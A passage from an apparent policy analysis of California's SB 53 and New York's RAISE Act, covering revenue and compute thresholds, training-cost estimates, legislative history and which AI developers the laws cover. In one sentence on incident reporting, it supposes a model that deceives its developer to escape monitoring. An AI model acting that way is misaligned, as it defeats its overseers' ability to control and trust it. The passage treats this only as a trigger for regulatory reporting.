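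On 1 January 2027, the company's 2026 revenue of $2 billion becomes the relevant figure. It must then publish a framework covering the November model and later ones. A model it releases in January needs the longer transparency report, including the risk summaries. The November model needs those summaries only if the company releases a substantially modified version. Under the normal schedule, the company sends California its first summary of any risk assessment on internal use by about the end of March. It must also give safety staff an anonymous channel for raising concerns and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. New York's act also takes effect on 1 January, so the company must register there too. Illinois will require a framework a year later.

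The funded laboratory has raised $5 billion from many investors, none of whom controls it. It has trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and sells nothing. If it does not release the model, it does not have to publish a transparency report, and its main duty is to report incidents. If it releases the model for free, it must publish the basic transparency report. It will need a framework only if its revenue exceeds $500 million in a year, starting the following January.

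This result fits poorly with the purpose of the test. SB 53 directs California's Department of Technology to recommend updates so that the definition of a large frontier developer "applies to well-resourced frontier developers", and a laboratory with $5 billion is well resourced by any ordinary standard. The test uses revenue as a proxy for resources, which fails for companies funded by investment. The result also depends on who provides the funding. If the same $5 billion came from a single technology company that took control in return, the laboratory would count as a large frontier developer from the day of the deal.

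The group-owned laboratory has 40 employees and $5 million in sales. A shipping and retail group with $30 billion in revenue owns 80 percent of it. On 1 March 2026, the laboratory starts a training run that it intends to take to 2 × 10^26 operations. That day it becomes both a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, and on the wording of SB 53 it needs a framework immediately, months before the model is finished. When it releases the model, it must publish the longer transparency report. These duties fall on the laboratory. The parent's revenue counts toward the $500 million test, but the parent is not a frontier developer itself because it has not trained a model.

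### How the figure reached $500 million

In early July 2025, SB 53 had no revenue condition and applied to every developer over the compute threshold. The draft included a finding that this threshold alone covered only highly resourced developers spending hundreds of millions of dollars. The bill's sponsors agreed and told legislators that the bill would place no burden on smaller companies.

The $100 million condition came out of a hearing on 16 July. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the analysis for that hearing, says the amendment was meant to avoid "over-burdening smaller startups". It says the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, agreed to the change, but does not name any company or group that requested it. The committee presented the condition as a response to the Working Group, which had concluded that training compute worked best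 as a first filter for finding developers who might deserve closer scrutiny. The committee used the Working Group's report selectively, since the report also advised against general thresholds based on the developer.

The committee took its revenue figure from a proposal Anthropic had published nine days earlier. *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* suggested exempting smaller developers and gave examples of cutoffs the company had discussed internally. Under those examples, a developer would be covered if its annual revenue reached around $100 million or if its annual research and development or capital spending reached around $1 billion. Anthropic did not present either figure as final, and it invited start-ups to comment on where the thresholds should be. The committee's amendment used only the revenue figure. The spending figure would have covered a laboratory with no sales and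 a billion-dollar research budget.

Amendments of 5 September raised the revenue threshold to $500 million. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the increase, a lower maximum fine and the removal of mandatory audits among the changes made "to address opposition concerns". The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill outright. The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet opposed it unless the legislature amended it.

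In the letters reprinted in the two analyses, no opponent asks for a higher revenue figure. The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies argued in both July and September that the bill should focus on a model's risk rather than its developer's size, and they still objected to the revenue condition after the increase. The Chamber of Progress attacked a $100 million threshold for the cost of compute, which was not in the bill. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that technology industry lobbying weakened the law. Industry pressure therefore probably explains why the figure rose, but these records do not show who proposed $500 million or why it was not $250 million or $1 billion.

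The Assembly passed the bill by 45 votes to 7 on 12 September, only a week after the amendments, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025). The Assembly committee noted that some groups might not have had time to update their positions.

The September amendments narrowed the bill for some developers and extended it to others. Under the July version, a developer with $50 million in revenue had no duties, whatever it had trained. The September version created the lower class of frontier developer, so that such a company had to make the basic reports and follow the whistleblower rules. Companies with between $100 million and $500 million in revenue gained the most, because they moved from the full set of duties to the basic one. Anthropic supported the result and wrote that smaller companies were less likely to develop powerful models and should not bear unnecessary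 burdens.

### Burden and ease of checking

The revenue test only matters to companies that have crossed the compute line, and a company that can pay for such a large training run can also pay for the framework. Crossing the line takes about 70 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, as calculated above, which would cost $140 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Ten compliance staff at $300,000 each would cost $3 million a year, or about 2 percent of that. The usual argument for the test, that small companies cannot afford the paperwork, is therefore weak in terms of money alone.

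The argument is stronger if the burden is staff time and legal risk. A young company has few people who understand its models well enough to write a framework, and they are probably the people building the models. Once the company publishes its framework, it can be fined for each failure to follow it. The law required much less new work from the biggest developers. In its letter of support, Anthropic pointed out that it, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft already had similar practices.

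Revenue is also much easier to check than compute. Companies track it constantly, outside accountants audit it, and listed companies publish it. An outside estimate of training compute can be wrong by a factor of three or more, while two accountants' figures for a company's revenue will usually differ by no more than a few percent. The advantage is smaller for private start-ups, which are the companies most likely to be near the $500 million threshold. They don't have to publish their accounts, so outsiders rely on leaks and press statements, which often give annualized figures. The attorney general could still get the actual figure in a lawsuit.

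### The delay and the jump in duties

A company that passes $500 million in revenue during a year does not count as large until the following January. If the start-up in the example earned its $2 billion evenly over 2026, it passed $500 million around the end of March and had no framework duty for the remaining nine months. The delay can be almost a year for a company that grows very quickly.

The wait can be even longer when measured from the time a company's sales reach a rate of $500 million a year. Suppose a developer launches its first product in July 2026 and immediately earns $80 million a month. Its revenue for 2026 is $480 million, so it is not large in 2027, even though its sales are running at $960 million a year. It becomes large in January 2028, 18 months after the launch. Developers can release several generations of models in that time. The same rule also delays the end of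 the duties, because a company whose sales collapse stays large until the next January.

The delay's one benefit is that it gives the start-up time to write a good framework, since it knows by spring that it will need one in January. That would justify a delay of a few months, but it is a poor reason for a delay of 18 months.

A second complaint is that the duties increase sharply at the $500 million threshold. One extra dollar of revenue can subject a company to the framework requirement, risk summaries, registration in New York and possible fines all at once. A company expecting to finish the year at $505 million could stay under the threshold by starting a $10 million contract in January instead of December.

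Postponing revenue to stay below $500 million would achieve little for most AI companies. The postponed revenue counts toward the next year's total, so a growing company gains one year at most, and holding back sales could make it less attractive to investors. A company whose revenue has settled near $500 million has more reason to try this, since it could stay below the threshold year after year. Dividing the business between two companies with the same owner would not help, because the affiliate rule would add their revenue together. Giving up control of a profitable subsidiary would work, but it would be a major sacrifice.

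A company that is about to become large can release its next model on 31 December instead of 2 January. It then avoids publishing risk summaries for that release without giving up any revenue. The framework will apply to the model from the next day, so the public loses only the account of how the company assessed the model before releasing it.

No company is publicly known to have held down its revenue, changed its ownership or moved a release date to stay below the $500 million threshold. Companies have had little time to do so, since SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and its first calendar year has not ended. Outsiders would also find it hard to notice, because they could not tell whether a contract was set to start in January for that reason.

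## New York's earlier training-cost test and why it was replaced

The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed on 12 June 2025 classified developers by how much they had spent on computing power for training. It did not yet include the $500 million revenue threshold or any other revenue condition, so it could have applied in full to a laboratory with no sales and exempted a company with billions in sales. Governor Hochul signed that text in December 2025 only after lawmakers had agreed to replace it.

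### The test the legislature passed

As passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost of more than $100 million. The definition also included any model distilled from such a model, meaning trained on its outputs, if the distillation used more than $5 million of compute.

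The bill defined a "large developer" as anyone who had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models. Large developers had to publish a safety and security protocol, report safety incidents within 72 hours, and hold back any model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The bill had no lower tier of developers with lighter duties.

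The two $100 million figures largely overlapped. A model that qualified by its own size had by definition cost more than $100 million, so its developer had already passed the spending total. The total could change the result only for a company whose frontier models were all distilled.

The bill also fixed how to price compute, since developers pay very different amounts for the same chips. Each developer assessed its own compute cost, within reason, using the "average published market prices of cloud compute in the United States" at the start of training. A company that owned its chips or had negotiated a large discount presumably still had to use the market average. The cost covered only the final training run and excluded salaries, data, failed attempts and earlier experiments. In *RTFB the RAISE Act*, a June 2025 close reading of the bill, the blogger Zvi called this rule as clear and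 generous as one could hope for.

The bill did not settle whether reinforcement learning after the main run was part of the "final training run", and it had no provision adding later fine-tuning to the operation count. It also did not specify which chips the average price should cover. An average over every chip on the market would have been useless for pricing a particular run, so developers would have had to choose the comparison chips themselves.

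The original definitions differed from the present ones in other ways. They covered any AI model, while the present law covers only foundation models, so a sufficiently large weather model could have been covered. A developer's own use of a model counted as deployment, unless the use was to develop or evaluate models. If a developer sold all its intellectual property rights in a frontier model, the buyer became the large developer.

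Some summaries of the original act misdescribe it. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) lists yearly audits, whistleblower protections and a requirement that at least one model cost more than $5 million. These provisions appear in the version that the New York State Senate printed in March 2025 but not in the text that passed. Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* describes the $100 million as annual spending, but the bill counted total spending across all years. A developer that spent $40 million a year on distilled frontier models would have crossed the threshold in its third year.

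### What 10^26 operations cost

Under the assumptions in the section on counting operations, a training run of 10^26 operations takes about 70 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. That costs $140 million at $2 per chip-hour, or $70 million at $1. New York would therefore have regulated a model trained with just over 10^26 operations as a frontier model at the higher price but not at the lower one, even though its capabilities would have been the same.

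Above about $1.43 an hour, every model over 10^26 operations also costs more than $100 million, so the cost condition has no effect. Below that price, the cost condition raises the compute threshold, so a developer paying $1 an hour could have used about 1.4 × 10^26 operations before the act applied.

Estimates of the cost of a 10^26 run fall on both sides of $100 million. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) put it at $70 million, assuming a rent of $1.80 per H100-hour, which they called rather optimistic. At that rent, a run that took 70 million hours would cost $126 million. Their total implies only about 39 million hours, so they must have assumed that each chip does about 1.8 times as much useful work per hour. People who agreed on the rent could still have disagreed about whether the act applied, because they could have made different assumptions about how much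 work each chip does.

In 2024, researchers expected the cost to keep falling. Heim and Koessler cite evidence that the amount of computation a dollar buys on AI chips doubles about every 2.1 years. At that pace, a $140 million run drops below $100 million after about a year. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing frontier AI, forecast a much steeper fall in the cost of a model with threshold-level capabilities, from over $150 million in 2024 to $1 million by 2028 and less than $100,000 before 2030. That forecast is for a given level of ability and includes better training methods that need fewer operations, so it doesn't mean that 10^26 operations will cost $1 million in 2028.

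In June 2025, a reader of Zvi's post noticed that the bill covered only models that met both its compute and cost thresholds. A model trained with more than 10^26 operations would therefore be exempt if its compute cost $99 million, and cheaper hardware would make it easier to stay below the cost threshold.

The price of renting an H100 chip fell for a while, then rose. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), a consultancy's survey, describes a dramatic drop between the chip's launch in 2023 and late 2025, including a cut of about 44 percent by Amazon's cloud business in June 2025. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), from a research firm that follows the chip industry, reports that the price of one-year contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026. By mid-October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions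 at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), one index showed customers paying $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53.

| Date | H100 price per hour | Kind of price | Cost of 70 million hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $1.70 | One-year contracts | $119 million |
| March 2026 | $2.35 | One-year contracts | $165 million |
| October 2026 | $2.74 | Index of transactions | $192 million |
| October 2026 | $3.53 | Median advertised price | $247 million |
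| October 2026 | $5.97 | Amazon's list price for reserved blocks | $418 million |

The last price comes from an updated version of the IntuitionLabs survey. All five totals are above $100 million, so a developer training on H100s could not have used the loophole under these assumptions. The range for October is still very wide. The bill specified "published" prices, which favors using advertised prices over what customers paid, although SemiAnalysis warns that advertised prices often lag behind the contract market.

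That word could have determined whether the test covered a model. Suppose a developer trains in an 8-bit number format that doubles the chips' speed, so that 10^26 operations take 35 million chip-hours. The run would cost $96 million at October's transaction price, which falls outside the test, but about $124 million at the median advertised price, which falls inside it.

For models that were not distilled, the cost condition could only remove models from the act, because they had to exceed 10^26 operations regardless of cost. The condition made it harder to predict which of these models the act covered, without adding any. It identified well-funded developers reasonably well, since every frontier training run that met the test cost more than $100 million.

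### What the distillation clause could reach

In *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*, a report for the news site Transformer, Lapowsky quotes unnamed sources who had read the governor's proposed changes. They said the distillation clause was meant to keep companies such as China's DeepSeek covered by the law. One said of its removal, "They just let China off the hook."

The text that passed gives this claim little support. Suppose a company distills another developer's frontier model with $6 million of compute. Its new model is a frontier model, but the act's duties applied only to large developers, and the company would need 17 such models to pass the $100 million threshold for that category. A foreign distiller would have come within the act only if it had spent heavily on several distillations or had also trained a very expensive model of its own.

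The clause also required the distilled model to be smaller than the original and to have "similar or equivalent capabilities", which a developer could dispute. The original had to meet the 10^26 and $100 million conditions itself, so a model distilled from a distilled model did not count. The definition covered only "supervised" learning, in which a model learns to reproduce given examples. A company that used a stronger model to score its own model's answers during reinforcement learning could have argued that this was not distillation.

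The clause would have mattered more for companies that were already large developers. A laboratory might train a model for $400 million, distill it into a smaller one with $20 million of compute, and sell most customers access to the smaller one. Under the original act, both would have been frontier models, and the laboratory could not have released either if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Under the present law, the smaller model is outside the safety framework if its own training used no more than 10^26 operations.

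The $5 million minimum was a late addition. The March 2025 draft treated any distillation of a frontier model as another frontier model, whatever it cost. In practice, the minimum spared large developers from applying the act to every small experiment. A commenter on Zvi's post thought it protected bystanders, such as a hedge fund whose intern distills a big model for a few hundred dollars, but the $100 million total already protected the hedge fund unless it had spent that much on frontier models.

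### How California's text took its place

The bill passed the Assembly by 119 votes to 22 and the Senate by 58 to 1, based on the party totals that Zvi gives. It went to the governor almost six months later. In November, Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025) reported that technology groups were pressing her to reject it. NetChoice, a trade association, and the American Innovators Network, a group backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, had already failed to stop it in the legislature.

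In December, Hochul proposed replacing the bill's entire text with that of California's SB 53. Lapowsky reported this from two people who had read the proposal, and Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported the same from its own sources. New York governors can negotiate such changes through "chapter amendments", in which the governor signs a bill and the legislature then passes a second one with the agreed changes. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* says Hochul reportedly threatened a veto if lawmakers refused the Californian text, then reached a compromise with the bill's Assembly sponsor, Alex Bores.

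The compromise kept California's definitions, including the revenue threshold. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that legislators negotiated some stronger measures back in, including the shorter deadline for incident reports and the higher fines for repeat violations. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) notes that Hochul had reportedly wanted a flat maximum fine of $1 million.

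Hochul signed the original bill on 19 December 2025 with a memo setting out the agreement. Lawmakers introduced the replacement in the Assembly as A9449 on 6 January 2026, and Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the companion bill, S8828, two days later. The replacement passed the second chamber on 11 March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and Hochul signed it on 27 March.

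The original act was due to take effect on 19 March, the ninetieth day after it became law. The amendment moved the date to 1 January 2027, but Hochul didn't sign it until eight days after 19 March. On a literal reading, the training-cost test was therefore in force in New York for about a week, though nobody appears to have enforced it.

Hochul gave two reasons for the changes. In her memo, quoted in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025), she objected that the bill imposed broad duties on large models "without adequate specificity". In her public statement, reported in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* (Andrews), she presented the law as "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states" while the federal government lagged behind. Neither reason explains why revenue is a better measure than training cost. The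 original definitions were already specific about training cost, since they included a dollar figure and a pricing rule. The legislative findings in the New York State Senate's amending bill don't mention revenue or training cost either. New York seems to have adopted the revenue threshold because it came with the rest of California's text.

Fox News' *Dem state lawmakers blame Big Tech pressure* reported that Bores blamed pressure from the technology industry. Leading the Future, a political fund financed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, attacked the bill in an advertisement against Bores's campaign for Congress the same week that news of the rewrite broke. One of Lapowsky's sources guessed that the fund had scared Governor Hochul. Her spokesperson replied that donations have no effect on government decisions. Bores, meanwhile, had recently held a fundraiser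 that brought in $250,000 for Hochul's campaign. Sources told The American Prospect that she had let the bill wait to extract as much as possible from both sides.

Industry groups wanted different things. Tech:NYC, the city's technology lobby, welcomed the alignment with California as a step toward "reducing patchwork policy" in its *Statement Following the Signing of the RAISE Act* (2025). But Lapowsky's sources said that during the negotiations the group had preferred some of the original RAISE wording to California's, and that Hochul's proposal went further than the group had asked. The reporting suggests that companies wanted a weaker law and that many wanted a uniform one, but it doesn't identify anyone who objected specifically to the training-cost test.

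### Four developers under both tests

The four companies below are invented. The costs assume a published price of $2 per H100-hour. Every company trains in the usual 16-bit format except the efficient giant, which trains in an 8-bit format at twice the speed.

| | Funded laboratory | Cheap distiller | Efficient giant | Established laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations in its only or largest run | 3 × 10^26 | 6 × 10^24, distilled from another company's frontier model | 1.2 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^26 |
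| Compute cost of that run | $420 million | $8 million | $84 million | $700 million |
| Revenue last year | None | $50 million | $20 billion | $10 billion |
| Original New York test | Large developer | No duties | No duties | Large developer |
| Present test | Frontier developer | No duties | Large frontier developer | Large frontier developer |

The funded laboratory's obligations changed the most. The original act required it to publish a protocol before deploying its model, and using the model inside the company for anything other than AI development counted as deployment. It now has only the basic duties, which carry no fine.

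The efficient giant, by contrast, goes from exempt to covered. Its low training cost kept it outside the original act, even though it had crossed the compute line and could easily afford to comply. The present test covers it because the test uses the company's $20 billion in revenue instead of its training cost. With ordinary 16-bit training, the same run would have cost $168 million, and the original act would have covered the company too. This gain from the new test therefore depends on cheap or unusually efficient training.

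The company that spends little on distilling a model has no duties under either test, despite the distillation clause. For the established laboratory, the change affects only the smaller models it distills from its flagship, which can now fall outside the law.

### Gains and losses from alignment

A developer can now use one count of computing operations and one revenue figure to determine how it is classified in California, New York and, since July 2026, Illinois. Under New York's original act, it would also have needed a market price for its chips, and it could have been a large developer in California but not New York, or vice versa. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) describes the scopes of the California and New York laws as identical apart from a few qualifiers in New York's.

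A shared test probably saves companies less work than shared documents do. A large company could have worked out its training costs in an afternoon, but writing a separate New York protocol to different requirements would have taken much longer. The public also gains less when a second state copies the first. As Lapowsky points out, the biggest developers already had these duties in California, so New York mainly added a second attorney general who could punish them.

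The new text covers some developers that the old one missed. A company that spent only $90 million training a model with 10^26 operations now has at least the basic duties, whatever its revenue. The present law also applies from the start of a training run, while the original covered only a person who "has trained" a frontier model. The March 2025 draft had required a basic protocol before training began, but that provision was removed before the June vote.

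However, New York gave up its full coverage of laboratories that spend heavily on training but have little revenue, and its coverage of large developers' distilled models. It also dropped its rule for companies that buy models. A company that now buys a frontier model outright, without taking over the developer, has not trained the model and does not clearly become a frontier developer. The new law does require a large developer to renew its disclosure statement when a frontier model changes ownership, so the drafters had considered such sales.

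Alignment also changed what a covered developer has to do. The ban on releasing unreasonably risky models disappeared, and the maximum fines fell by nine-tenths. A first violation now costs a developer at most $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one at most $3 million instead of $30 million. But the definition of a catastrophe became broader in one respect, with the threshold falling from 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50.

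The incident reporting rules also became narrower. Under the original act, a developer had to report the theft of a frontier model's weights if the theft gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Under the present act, it has to report a theft only if the theft has led to death or injury, unless the event fits another category. The San Francisco Public Press described this as turning an early warning system into "an exercise in post-disaster documentation". The criticism is fair for stolen weights, because the state may learn of the theft only after someone has used the model to do harm. It is slightly overstated for the rules as a whole, because a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can still trigger a report before anyone is hurt.

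## Which companies fall inside and outside

Five companies probably count as large frontier developers in 2026: xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The evidence is strongest for xAI and weakest for Meta. No public evidence shows that Microsoft, Amazon or Nvidia has crossed the compute threshold, although each has annual revenue far above $500 million. Mistral and the leading Chinese developers appear to be well under the compute threshold. Outsiders have almost no evidence about the best-funded start-ups.

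Most of the operation counts in the table below are estimates from Epoch AI's model-by-model list, which dates from mid-2025. The counts for DeepSeek and Moonshot are calculated from the developers' published figures, at six operations per active parameter per token. Revenue is for 2025 or the nearest financial year, because 2025 revenue determines a company's class throughout 2026. The revenue figures for private companies come from press reports and are less precise than those that listed companies publish.

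| Company | Run with a public figure (operations) | Revenue with affiliates | Probable class in 2026 | Evidence on compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, with SpaceX | Grok 4, about 5 × 10^26 | Over $10 billion | Large frontier developer | Strong |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5, 6.4 × 10^25 (later estimate apparently above 10^26) | About $13 billion | Large frontier developer | Good |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4, 1.5 × 10^26 | Several billion dollars | Large frontier developer | Good, mainly from the company itself |
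| Google | Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 5 × 10^25 | About $400 billion | Large frontier developer | Fair, indirect |
| Meta | Llama 4 Behemoth, 5.2 × 10^25 | About $200 billion | Large frontier developer, less certainly | Weak, indirect |
| Microsoft | None on Epoch's list | About $300 billion | Outside on public evidence | Weak |
| Amazon | None on Epoch's list | About $700 billion | Outside on public evidence | Weak |
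| Nvidia | Nemotron-4 340B, 1.8 × 10^25 | About $200 billion | Outside on public evidence | Fair |
| Alibaba | Qwen2.5-72B, 7.9 × 10^24 | Over $100 billion | Outside on public evidence | Weak for newer models |
| DeepSeek, with High-Flyer | DeepSeek-V3, 3.3 × 10^24 | Not published | Outside | Fair |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2, 3.0 × 10^24 | Not published | Outside | Fair |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 2, 2.1 × 10^25 | Probably under $500 million | Outside | Fair |
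| Safe Superintelligence | None | Little or none | Outside, or frontier developer | None |
| Thinking Machines | None | Little | Outside, or frontier developer | None |
| Reflection AI | None | Little or none | Outside, or frontier developer | None |

Nearly all the doubt about how to classify these companies is about compute. Only Mistral, DeepSeek and Moonshot could plausibly have revenue near $500 million, and revenue doesn't affect their classification as long as they stay under the compute threshold.

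### How outsiders estimate a training run

Companies rarely say how many operations they used to train a model, so Epoch AI calculates some totals from published details and infers the rest from test scores or, for video models, from how users rate the output. In mid-2025, Epoch listed 33 models at or above 10^25 operations and another 22 that it thought were smaller but could not rule out. Several important entries, such as OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, have no number, only Epoch's judgment that the developers probably trained them on that scale.

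Epoch tested the score-based method on models whose training compute it knew, leaving each one out in turn and estimating it from the others. The average error was a factor of 2.2. The method estimated 4.6 × 10^24 operations for DeepSeek-V2, compared with an actual total of 1.0 × 10^24. Its estimate was nearly double the actual figure for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B and about a third too low for the largest Llama 3 model.

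Efficiently trained models score better than their compute would predict, so the method tends to overestimate their compute. Epoch tries to limit this by fitting its curve only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. It also declined to estimate Gemini 2.0 Pro's compute from its scores, because training methods had improved since the models on the curve came out.

The estimate in Anthropic's row is too uncertain to classify the company. Epoch reasoned that Claude Opus 4 was larger than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and perhaps comparable with GPT-4.5 and Grok 3. It concluded that Anthropic had probably used between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 operations, which is between half and double the threshold. Epoch's point estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 is over the threshold, but Epoch labels it speculative.

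Anthropic provided better evidence in December 2026, when it wrote that public estimates of its training compute had typically been too high and that it had trained most of the Claude models released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations. The word "most" implies that at least one model used more.

Anthropic also has the hardware to reach the compute threshold. According to Epoch AI, the largest known AI data center is Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle, which has computing power equal to about 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips. A training run using all of it at 40 percent utilization would reach 10^26 operations in about four days.

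### OpenAI, Google and Meta

Epoch's mid-2025 list puts OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 operations, below the threshold, and labels the estimate "low-precision". Shen and Lim count three models above the threshold in *Landmark laws for AI transparency*, an explainer that the United States Studies Centre published after Governor Newsom signed SB 53. On their chart of Epoch's data, the three appear to be GPT-4.5, Grok 3 and Grok 4. The mid-2025 list omits Grok 4, so it presumably predates the chart's data, and Epoch had probably raised its GPT-4.5 estimate in between. Singer and Phillips-Robins also wrote in October 2025 that outside analysts placed recent models from OpenAI and xAI above the threshold.

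Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes GPT-5 as smaller than Grok 4. But California and New York cover anyone who "has trained" a frontier model, so if GPT-4.5 exceeded the compute threshold, OpenAI is a frontier developer even if all its later models are smaller.

No detailed published estimate puts a Google model over 10^26 operations, but the growth in training compute suggests that Google has crossed that threshold. Epoch estimates that Gemini 1.0 Ultra, announced in December 2023, took 5 × 10^25 operations, so Google needed only to double its largest training run to reach 10^26. Epoch also estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At half that pace, Google would have crossed the threshold within a year.

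A commenter in the forum discussion *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* goes further and guesses that Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 are sized for 10 to 25 times the compute of the original GPT-4. Using Epoch's estimate for GPT-4, that would be 2.1 × 10^26 to 5.3 × 10^26 operations. This is one person's guess, so it is only weak evidence for the same conclusion.

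Meta is harder to classify. Epoch estimates that Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, and it has good information for this estimate because Meta published the model's size and the amount of training data. Its estimate of 5.2 × 10^25 for Llama 4 Behemoth is preliminary because Meta was still training the model at the time. Any estimates beyond these two are inferred from hardware. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes a tool in which Epoch has, since September 2026, estimated the computing capacity of five developers: Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, as Epoch now calls xAI.

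These estimates combine the compute used for research, training and serving customers. They can show that a company has more than enough compute for a training run above 10^26 operations, but this is weaker evidence than an estimate of an actual run. Still, a company that has this much hardware and wants to build leading models has probably done at least one such run.

### xAI and the revenue of its affiliates

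xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, is the model with the best claim to have crossed the line. Epoch estimates 4.6 × 10^26 operations and gives this its "high-precision" label. If that label carries the same margin as the top grade in Epoch's database, a factor of three either way, the lowest plausible figure is about 1.5 × 10^26, which is still over. xAI's own announcement said that it had used ten times the compute of previous leading models. Epoch puts GPT-4o, one of those models, at 3.8 × 10^25, and ten times that is 3.8 × 10^26. Two fairly independent routes therefore lead to similar totals.

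xAI meets the revenue threshold because SpaceX bought it in February 2026, and the billions of dollars SpaceX earns from rocket launches and satellite internet count toward xAI's total. This makes it unnecessary to know how much xAI earns from Grok. Revenue might have been a closer question if xAI had remained independent, because it was founded in 2023 and trained the largest known model in the world within two years, before it had much time to sell anything.

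The purchase probably didn't change xAI's classification under SB 53. Elon Musk already controlled both companies, which made them affiliates. When the law took effect on 1 January 2026, xAI could therefore count SpaceX's 2025 revenue, along with that of X, the social network it had absorbed in 2025. Under a test that counted only sales of AI models, xAI might have been an ordinary frontier developer, with no duty to publish a framework and no exposure to fines.

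DeepSeek also has a wealthy affiliate, High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund that financed it. Liang Wenfeng founded both. If DeepSeek ever trains a frontier model, whether it counts as a large developer will probably depend on High-Flyer's revenue, and a hedge fund's revenue can vary widely from year to year. A fund that manages $10 billion and charges 1 percent a year plus a fifth of any gains would earn $100 million in a flat year and $1.1 billion in a year when its investments rise by 50 percent. A developer financed this way could therefore count as large one January and not the next because of changes in the Chinese stock market.

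DeepSeek and Moonshot appear to be below the compute threshold of 10^26 operations for now. DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.3 × 10^24 operations. A training run would have to be 30 times as large to reach the threshold. Singer and Phillips-Robins placed DeepSeek's latest models below it in October 2025. Moonshot's Kimi K2, with 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion training tokens, used slightly less compute than V3.

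These margins are wide enough that ordinary errors in the estimates don't matter, although both companies have had time to train larger models since. Epoch's highest figure for a Chinese model is a low-precision estimate of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, for Zhipu's GLM-4-Plus. Alibaba's status is less certain than DeepSeek's or Moonshot's because it has not disclosed the compute used to train its newer Qwen models. It is also the only one of the three that would certainly be a large frontier developer from the first day of a qualifying training run.

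Mistral, in France, is in a similar position to the Chinese companies. Epoch estimated from details of the training cluster, an earlier model and test scores that Mistral Large 2 used 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP of training compute. Mistral's next training run would have to be nearly five times as large to reach the compute threshold. If it did, whether the company needed a safety framework would depend on its revenue, which is growing fast enough that the answer could change from one year to the next.

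### Great revenue and no known frontier model

Only training a frontier model makes a company a frontier developer. Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia are among the richest companies in the world, but neither their wealth nor their role as suppliers puts them in that class. Amazon and Microsoft rent out computers on which other companies train frontier models, and Nvidia makes most of the chips. Amazon's share in the New Carlisle data center therefore doesn't affect its classification if Anthropic does the training there.

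Microsoft trains its own models, including MAI-1-preview, which it announced in August 2025 and said it had trained on about 15,000 H100s. At 40 percent utilization, those chips would need more than six months of continuous work to reach 10^26 operations, so the model was probably below the threshold, though later models might not be. Microsoft's large shareholding in OpenAI doesn't help classify Microsoft. If the shareholding amounted to control, the affiliate rule would add Microsoft's revenue to OpenAI's total, but it would not attribute OpenAI's compute to Microsoft.

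Epoch's estimate of 1.8 × 10^25 for Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B is of good quality, and even three times that is only about half the threshold. However, the model was already a year old when Epoch drew up the list.

Epoch exhaustively reviewed recent releases from seven developers that it knew had enough hardware: Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia and ByteDance. Amazon was not among them, so Epoch presumably gave its models only the brief check that it gave other developers in its database. Epoch could have missed a large training run by Amazon more easily than one by Microsoft, so Amazon's absence from the list is weaker evidence that it has done none.

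Each of the three companies could change class immediately by starting a training run meant to exceed 10^26 operations, and the public might not learn of it for months.

### The apparently empty middle class

No company is publicly known to be in the lower tier of frontier developers, those with revenue of $500 million or less. xAI would have been the obvious example if it had no affiliates.

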